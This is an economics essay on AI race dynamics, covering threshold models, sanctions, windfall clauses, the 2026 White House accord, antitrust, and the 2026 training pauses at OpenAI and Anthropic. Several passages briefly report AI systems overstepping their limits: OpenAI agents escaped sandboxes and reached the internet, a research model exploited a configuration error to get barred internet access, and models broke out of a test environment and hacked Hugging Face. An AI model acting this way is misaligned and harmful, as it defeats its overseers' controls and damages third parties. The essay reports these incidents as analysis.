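Where both firms prefer to race, making pacing more profitable is one way to change their minds. If safety research moves the threshold faster, a pacing firm can grow faster without danger. The next table shows the effect at a constant hazard of 0.4, with α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3.

| Speed of the safety threshold, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Result |
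|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.417 | The firms cannot pace forever |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.435 | 0.417 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.465 | 0.417 | The racing profile is no longer an equilibrium |

Pacing becomes possible when g reaches 0.6, and the racing profile stops being an equilibrium above 0.8. The improvements needed are large. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 requires safety work to advance 20 per cent faster, permanently, while the firms' maximum speed stays the same.

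A single breakthrough would not move firms from racing to pacing. Suppose researchers lift the threshold by 0.2 in one step, and it then keeps moving at its old speed. Two firms at the old threshold can race safely for 0.4 units of time before they reach the new one. They then face the same choice as before, because the cutoffs depend on how fast the threshold moves, not on where it is.

Section 3 also showed that safety work can backfire if it reduces the danger above the threshold without raising the threshold itself. Funders would therefore want to know whether a method raises the threshold, by letting companies verify that a more capable system is safe, or only makes an unsafe system somewhat less likely to cause a disaster.

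Fudenberg and Koh treat g as given, so they don't ask who would pay to raise it. At a hazard of 0.4, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 would increase each firm's value by about 4 per cent if both then switched from racing to pacing. If only one firm paid for the research to raise g, its rival would gain just as much. Firms would therefore tend to fund too little of this research, even ignoring the benefit to everyone else.

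In Gan's model, as section 7 noted, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive. If productivity rose by half and the labs kept their original speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 51 per cent. It falls only to 59 per cent because they raise the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50 to 78 per cent. If productivity doubled, they would raise that share to 95 per cent, the maximum, and the chance of catastrophe would be 44 per cent, compared with 32 per cent at their original speed. More productive safety research is still worth having in these cases, because the faster racing cancels only between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

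### Sanctions on the whole industry

A government could also make racing less profitable. Suppose that whenever the frontier is above the threshold, the government has a constant chance per unit of time of permanently closing the whole industry. For a firm that cares only about profits, closure is the same as a disaster, because either way both firms earn nothing afterwards. The shutdown risk therefore adds directly to the hazard.

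At a hazard of 0.4 and a g of 0.5, an extra shutdown risk of 0.1 brings the total hazard to the lower cutoff, and the firms can pace. An extra risk above 0.6 takes it past the upper cutoff, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. If a unit of time lasted ten years, these would be shutdown risks of about 1 and 6 per cent a year. The threat costs nothing while it works, because firms that pace never trigger it.

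If the firms race anyway, a shutdown may come before the disaster. Without the sanction, a permanent race at a hazard of 0.4 is certain to end in disaster. A shutdown risk of 0.1 reduces the share of races that end in disaster to four in five, and a risk of 0.6 reduces it to two in five.

A milder penalty might be enough, such as a government levy that takes a fixed share of both firms' profits while the frontier is above the threshold. At a hazard of 0.4, joint racing is worth only 4 per cent more than joint pacing, so a 4 per cent levy removes the advantage. If the levy is above 20 per cent, a leader at the threshold would rather pace even against a rival that always races, so joint racing is no longer an equilibrium. These percentages are small because the example is close to the lower cutoff. At a hazard of 0.1, the levy would have to be 16 per cent before the firms could pace.

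But firms have to believe that the penalty would be imposed. A government that depends on AI companies for tax revenue or military technology might not want to close them all for a small breach. The grim trigger in Section 4 has the same weakness. A moderate levy may be more credible. *Who's Driving?* (2025) proposes graduated sanctions for a related model of AGI development. It argues that mutual cooperation can beat defection if sanctions come with credible verification and controls on entry, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections as one precedent.

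Under an industry-wide sanction, if two firms are level and each expects the other to race, neither can lower the shutdown risk by slowing down alone, because the other still sets the frontier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the loss from a disaster cancels out when a firm compares moving first with moving second, because it falls on everyone whoever causes it. An industry-wide sanction would cancel out in the same way. It can make firms prefer joint pacing, but they may still need a published threshold or a conditional promise to achieve it.

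Punishing only the firm that breaks the rules would deter a lone racer more strongly, but we could no longer use the cutoffs to predict what happens, because closing one firm does not end the other's profits. The survivor may gain a great deal from its rival's closure, so if both firms were racing and the government closed them one at a time, each might keep going in the hope that the other would be closed first. To analyse this, we would have to specify what the survivor earns, how likely the government is to catch each firm, and whether the danger falls once the leading firm is closed.

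The government would also do better to penalise firms for exceeding the threshold, which would spare a follower that is still catching up. A penalty for developing quickly would fall on that follower, even though the leader may be waiting for it so that both can pace.

### Sharing the prize

Firms have less reason to race if the winner keeps less. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI developers promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model from section 7, in which teams give up safety to win.

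In section 7's example, two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, and the stronger team can choose a safety level of only 0.3. Suppose both teams have promised to donate a share of the prize, and each values donated money at 60 per cent of money it keeps.

| Share of the prize pledged | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
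| None | 0.30 | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 52% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 1 | 0% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

In the last row, the winner gives away four fifths of the prize and is still more than twice as well off, because it is now certain to get a prize. The loser benefits from the donations and has less to gain from overtaking, so the leader can act safely.

The pledge has to be larger when the teams are closer together. The teams would have to pledge everything to guarantee full safety however small the gap. If they did so before knowing their capabilities, each would expect a payoff of 0.6, compared with 0.24 in section 7's race without a clause.

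Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn each other's capabilities. The clause's weak point is enforcement, because a firm that has just won control of a transformative technology may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to collect the money.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the effect of sharing depends on how the firms do it. Suppose they pool their profits and split them equally. If the hazard is 0.6 and each firm chooses once between racing and pacing, each gets 0.400 when both pace, 0.385 when both race and 0.377 when only one races. This turns Section 3's prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each firm does best by matching the other's choice. At a hazard of 0.4, pooling doesn't help, because the firms earn more in total when both race, however they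 divide the profits.

A levy that takes a larger share as profits grow could work even there. Suppose it lets a firm keep only twice as much when its profits quadruple. This halves α and β, which in turn halves the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5. The hazard of 0.4 is now between them, so the firms can pace. The levy also makes safe progress less rewarding, which might matter if development were costly, as it is for real firms.

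Gan considers having labs share the technology itself. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance a frontier they all use. Each lab would then take account of the full danger its research creates, and they would all slow to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly. Gan treats this as an ideal. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

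Instant sharing would achieve less in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the fastest firm alone determines the frontier. A firm would no longer gain a lead by racing, but it could not slow the frontier by holding back while its rival kept racing.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of oversight, under which each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have a team check that this monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and let independent board members review the findings. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not mention how fast companies may develop AI.

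Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Each lab still chooses how much computing power to put into capability research and gains as much as before from speeding up. If the audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would also raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on capability research.

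That common rule would leave almost no computing power for capability research. Gan also calculates a milder rule, limited to delaying the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months. With safety shares at their usual 5 per cent, the best rule of this kind limits capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent. In this model, a modest common limit on speed therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe somewhat more than a fivefold increase in safety effort without such a limit.

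These results follow largely from how Gan sets up the model. Each lab chooses its research share once, so an audit cannot affect the race by showing rivals what a lab is doing, which is how an outside evaluator helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accord could therefore do more than Gan's model implies if auditors' findings reached the other companies quickly. But Gan points out that the accord does not require companies to publish the findings, and at a low hazard even immediate disclosure would not get firms to pace. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would still leave each company free to choose its speed.

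### Would a common limit protect the leading firms?

Critics object that rules on frontier AI would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz as recent critics. The way governments write the rules can add to this suspicion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the White House discussed regulating frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in August 2026, while smaller labs complained.

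In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that companies may instead support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace with rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's numbers fit this explanation. At an effective hazard of 0.9, moving from joint racing to joint pacing makes each firm 16 per cent more valuable, without excluding anyone. But a company could want both relief from this pressure and protection from new competitors, so its support for a rule is weak evidence of either motive.

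Rules differ in how they affect smaller firms. A limit at the safety threshold helps a smaller firm catch up. In the base example, a firm with half the leader's profit catches up in just under half a unit of time if the leader paces, but never does if the leader races. A trailing firm adds no danger in this model, so the critics would be right to suspect a rule that imposed heavy costs on firms far below the threshold, since it would have no safety purpose.

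Other models give the critics more reason to worry. Keeping firms out can reduce the risk if every lab adds a danger of its own, as in Gan's model, or if more rivals make each firm less careful, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find. They list consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances. Their co-author Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. The controls on entry in *Who's Driving?* would also favour established developers. Such controls have a practical purpose, because a newcomer that reaches the threshold and keeps racing can lead the others to stop holding back. A limit that applies equally to every firm at the threshold would restrain that newcomer without keeping it out of the market.

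A government could also challenge the leading firms, rather than protect them, by supporting a competitor that puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this improves the outcome in some circumstances, partly because private firms respond by becoming more cautious.

Rival companies that agree on a limit among themselves risk breaching competition law, because an agreement to develop more slowly delays better products for customers. According to Gan, the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns.

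Gan replies that the law can treat agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the US Department of Justice assesses qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by a rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. Gan does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. The model contains no prices or customer demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain or lose from a slower race.

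Fudenberg and Koh's model can't rule out harmful collusion either, because it assumes that firms profit from advancing together (α > β). Its firms would therefore have no wish to slow down jointly if there were no danger, but real firms might. If β were 2.2 and α still 2, two level firms would each be worth 0.333 if both stood still and 0.313 if both raced, even if the technology were perfectly safe. They would then welcome a joint slowdown whether or not the technology was dangerous, and could present it as a safety measure.

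A competition authority would therefore want evidence of the danger from someone other than the firms. An independently set threshold could provide that evidence, and the firms could agree to restrict only development above it, without coordinating on prices. A government rule would make a private agreement unnecessary, but the leading firms would then have more reason to influence where the government sets the threshold.

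## How well do the assumptions fit the AI industry, and what do the pauses of 2026 show?

Several assumptions in Fudenberg and Koh's moving-threshold model don't fit the AI industry, and the errors shift its results in different directions. We can see the effect of each by changing one assumption at a time and keeping the base example's profits, discount rate and safety speed. With a constant hazard above the threshold, joint pacing is worth 0.400, and two tied firms can pace if the hazard is at least 0.5.

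### What firms know about the danger

Both firms in the model know where the safety threshold is and how dangerous crossing it would be. Real companies are often unsure even about their own systems. In September 2026, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet.

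Uncertainty about the hazard makes racing more attractive. Suppose two firms think the hazard above the threshold is equally likely to be 0 or 1.2, an average of 0.6. If they knew it was 0.6, joint racing would be worth 0.385 and they could pace. But racing is worth 0.500 if the hazard is 0 and 0.313 if it is 1.2, an average of 0.406, so they race. A firm can lose no more than its future profits, so lowering the hazard from 0.6 to 0 adds more to the value of racing than raising it to 1.2 takes away.

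The result changes if the firms can learn more by waiting. If research revealed the true hazard, they would race if it was 0 and pace if it was 1.2, which is worth 0.450 on average. They would rather pace for up to 0.83 units of time to learn the hazard than race forever without knowing it. The model leaves out this reason for going slowly.

The model assumes that firms agree on the hazard, which makes pacing look easier than it is. If one firm puts the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the second prefers joint racing and won't pace, whatever the first does. The more optimistic firm therefore decides the outcome, and with more firms the lowest estimate is likely to be even lower.

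### Safety work that firms control

The safety threshold in the model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, but companies think their own actions affect safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of disaster from AI development is not fixed but depends on how developers build and test their systems. While Anthropic delayed its next model in late 2026, it moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security and began moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

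If firms that slow down also speed up safety work, pacing becomes more profitable. Suppose the threshold rises at 0.5 while the firms race but at 0.7 while they pace, because they move spare staff and computing power to safety work. Joint pacing is then worth 0.435 instead of 0.400, and the hazard at which firms can pace falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The model is therefore too pessimistic on this point, unless safety research depends so much on new frontier models that slowing down delays it, as in section 2.

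Amodei's September essay gives a reason to think that researchers could, at least for now, learn a great deal without a more capable model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him describing current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well.

### How close the competitors are

The model has two identical firms, and its pacing results are strongest when neither is ahead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He uses this to argue that a six-week delay is a large sacrifice, so he has a reason to stress how close the race is.

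Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have pulled away from everyone else (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Two leaders a few months apart would fit the model reasonably well, but even that gap can matter. In section 3, at an effective hazard of 0.6, two evenly matched firms could pace, but a leader that earned 20 per cent more than its rival preferred to race.

A third competitor that keeps racing limits how much the first two can delay the frontier by slowing down. Suppose the two US leaders are nine months ahead of a Chinese developer that never slows down. If they slow to half speed, it catches up after 18 months. If they stop completely, it catches up after nine. Either way, the frontier reaches any later capability level at most nine months later than in a full race.

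If only US companies slow down, their lead of 6 to 12 months is the most time they can gain. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. That would need a larger lead or slower progress by Chinese developers, which may be why he also supports limits on chip exports to China and stronger protection against model theft. If Chinese developers depend on copying US models, a US slowdown would slow them too and could gain more time.

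### Costs and sudden steps

The model assumes that development costs nothing, so a firm saves no money by slowing down. In reality, development is extremely expensive. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of US GDP in 2027.

If racing uses up 10 per cent of a firm's profits and pacing uses up 5 per cent, then at a hazard of 0.4 joint pacing is worth more than joint racing (0.380 against 0.375). Without these costs, joint racing was worth more. Assuming that development is free therefore biases the model towards racing, and the bias could be large in AI, where firms spend so much on development.

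A firm in the model, however, keeps earning a profit when it pauses, while a company that has borrowed or raised money to build data centres may need rapid growth to satisfy its investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that Anthropic was "scraping together" two consecutive profitable quarters while it prepared to sell shares to the public. A pause is harder for a company whose value lies almost entirely in future growth than for the firm in the model.

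Progress in the model is also smooth, so a firm can stay exactly at the threshold. Real companies advance in steps, because each new generation of AI models needs a large training run. Suppose each step raises capability by 0.1. A firm that wants to stay within the threshold has to wait until a whole step fits, so it is usually slightly below the threshold. Pacing is then worth 0.382 instead of 0.400. At a hazard of 0.6, joint racing in the same steps is worth 0.387, so two firms that would pace under smooth progress race instead.

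The maximum speed of development may not stay constant either. Amodei writes in his September essay that AI systems have begun to help build their successors. If this doubled a racing firm's speed but did not speed up safety work, the firm would pull away from the threshold three times as fast, at 1.5 per unit of time instead of 0.5. Both cutoffs would triple, to 1.5 and 3. In the base example, where the hazard rises with distance, the effective hazard would also rise, but only from 0.9 to about 2.1, so the firms could still pace but would be closer to the point at which they prefer to race.

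### What a disaster costs the firms

A disaster in the model costs a firm its future profits and nothing else. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms took any of the harm to society into account, pacing would be easier to support and firms would always race in fewer cases. It might not take much. At a hazard of 0.4, two level firms are willing to pace if they treat the harm to others as equal to a quarter of their own value. (This assumes that the harm grows in line with profits.)

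The people who run AI companies may well care this much. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Amodei says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But this concern doesn't help a firm that is level with a rival it expects to keep racing, because the frontier would advance just as far if the firm slowed down alone.

The model also leaves out accidents that hurt mainly the firm responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, along with four other services. Accidents like this can lead to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers without ending the industry. A firm can reduce its own risk of such an accident by slowing down alone, which gives it an ordinary reason to pause even if it is level with its rival and the rival keeps racing.

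### What company leaders said

In January 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Amodei both favoured a pause that every competitor would join. If they meant it, their companies were not in Deadlock, since they preferred joint restraint to joint racing. But a firm that wanted to race could have said the same, expecting that it would never have to pause because its competitors would never all agree.

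In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This partly fits the model, in which a firm that is level with a racing rival can't lower the frontier by stopping. But between the cutoffs, a leader in the model is more willing to wait if its lead is small, because the rival catches up sooner and both can then pace. Anthropic would pause only with a large lead, as we would expect from a company that did not count on its rivals to slow down once they had caught up.

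The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed in July. According to Fudenberg and Koh, 1,386 people had signed it by mid-September, and the signatories want the US government to support international work on ways to slow down frontier AI. This request makes most sense if they think companies would slow down once they could check on each other. However, employees can't commit their employers to anything by signing.

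On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised, as Amodei had, to admit outside evaluators, and xAI's Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed Amodei's whole plan.

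Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases while research continues would not be pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense, because a firm that keeps developing in secret is building a head start (section 6).

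Governments then made a general slowdown less likely. According to Alberto, Donald Trump rejected the idea, and China's leadership dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Their opposition also made it less risky for companies to support a slowdown, since nobody was likely to make them follow through.

Martin, a national security expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In the terms of section 1, this is closer to an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a firm would race even with that assurance. The statements of 2026 don't show which game the companies are in, because a company would have had reasons to make them in either one.

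### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies held back some work in 2026, which is better evidence than their statements. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was partial, with smaller training runs and evaluations continuing. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

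OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not seem to expect the race to slow. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), he speaks of an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar development outside OpenAI.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time the company stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, after fixing the flaws its own agents had found and tightening its monitoring.

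On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that no incident had prompted it. UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

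The two companies also held back finished models. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A company that withholds a model gives up revenue and makes it easier for rivals to compete, but it may still use the model to develop the next one. Anthropic has partly addressed this problem with a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research.

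### Did rivals match the pauses or exploit them?

In August, several companies briefly seemed to have slowed down together. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a motor race under a yellow flag, when no driver may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. A lull in releases can also happen by chance, when several companies are between models.

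As far as the public record shows, no other company matched the later pauses. Hours after Amodei's announcement in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans AI should become. UA.News describes this as a proposal for the industry, not a delay of OpenAI's own training.

It is just as hard to show that a rival exploited a pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training, but training and testing a model takes far longer than that, so the release can't have been a response. Better evidence would be that a rival brought forward a training run, or bought more computing power for one, after it learned of the pause.

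If one company slowed down while the other carried on at full speed, that would not prove that cooperation had failed, because this could happen in both the racing and the pacing equilibrium. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. The two equilibria look different only after the follower has caught up, and six weeks is probably too short for that if the gap is several months.

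OpenAI resumed on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so for 22 days a rival relying on public statements could have believed that OpenAI was still paused. If companies are to base their restraint on what rivals do, they need to learn about restarts at least as quickly as they learn about pauses.

### What a lone pause says about the danger

We can estimate how dangerous a profit-maximising leader must think the technology is before it will slow down alone. Suppose that racing would double its profits every year if its rivals stood still, and that safety work raises the threshold half as fast as a racing firm advances. If the leader slows to the pace of the threshold, it gives up growth at a rate of 0.35 per year. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, slowing down is worthwhile only when that hazard exceeds 0.35 per year, which means a 29 per cent chance each year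 of a disaster that ends the whole industry.

If smaller-scale research made up for half of the lost progress, the figure would fall to 16 per cent a year. The growth rates are invented, but they show that fast-growing companies that care only about profit need a strong reason to slow down alone. The calculation applies only to a firm that is ahead, since a firm level with a racing rival can't reduce the shared hazard by itself.

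A company might also pause because it fears lawsuits, wants a better reputation, has a technical fault to repair or expects its rivals to follow, so a pause alone does not show that the company thinks the risk of disaster is very high. The table lists what we would expect to see in each case.

| Reason for pausing | What we would expect to see | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High shared hazard | The firm slows down while it is ahead, even without an incident of its own, and stays slow if its rivals race | Anthropic's delay followed no incident, but it is too short to show what the company would do if its rivals kept racing |
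| Hope that rivals will follow | The firm gives its rivals proof quickly and ends or extends the pause according to their response | Both companies tied the end of a pause to their own security work |
| Liability or a technical fault | The pause follows the firm's own accident and ends with the repair, whatever rivals do | Both of OpenAI's pauses followed accidents, and the September one ended after repairs |
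| Reputation | The firm publicises the pause widely but loses little capability or revenue | Anthropic publicised its delay and kept releasing products |

OpenAI's September pause fits the third row best. Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei published his second essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. UA.News reports that the share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most in history.

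Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the sceptical case in more detail. Outsiders cannot confirm the delay because they did not see Anthropic's original training schedule. The delay also did not interrupt the company's sales, since it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. However, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. It listed the delay as a risk to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, so the delay was probably real, as Tech Trenches also accepts.

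A good reputation can also offset some of what a company loses by slowing down. Amodei tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then often become interested in the same practices. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the overall effect is good, because Anthropic also encourages others to race by racing itself. But if a cautious company finds it easier to hire researchers, it may slow down alone at a lower hazard than the calculation above suggests.

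The kind of rule a company asks for is also evidence of its motives. A limit at a fixed capability level lets followers catch up, while an equal delay for everyone keeps the leader ahead. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, which would preserve a lead measured in months. The rule could still be a sensible safety measure, but a leader would give up more by supporting a fixed limit, so that support would be stronger evidence that it cares about safety.

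Share prices might eventually help distinguish between the explanations. If investors thought companies were racing between the two cutoffs, credible news of a joint slowdown should make those companies more valuable. AI stocks fell after the September announcements, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded then, so the fall may have come from chip makers and other suppliers, which lose sales in any slowdown.

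Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of Amodei's November essay. This is weak evidence as well, because investors already knew about the delay from the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason. A cleaner test would be an unexpected pause that outsiders could verify, while both companies' shares were trading. If investors expected the rival to take advantage, the rival's shares should rise and the pausing company's should fall. If they expected the rival to pause too, and thought both companies would be better off, both share prices should rise.
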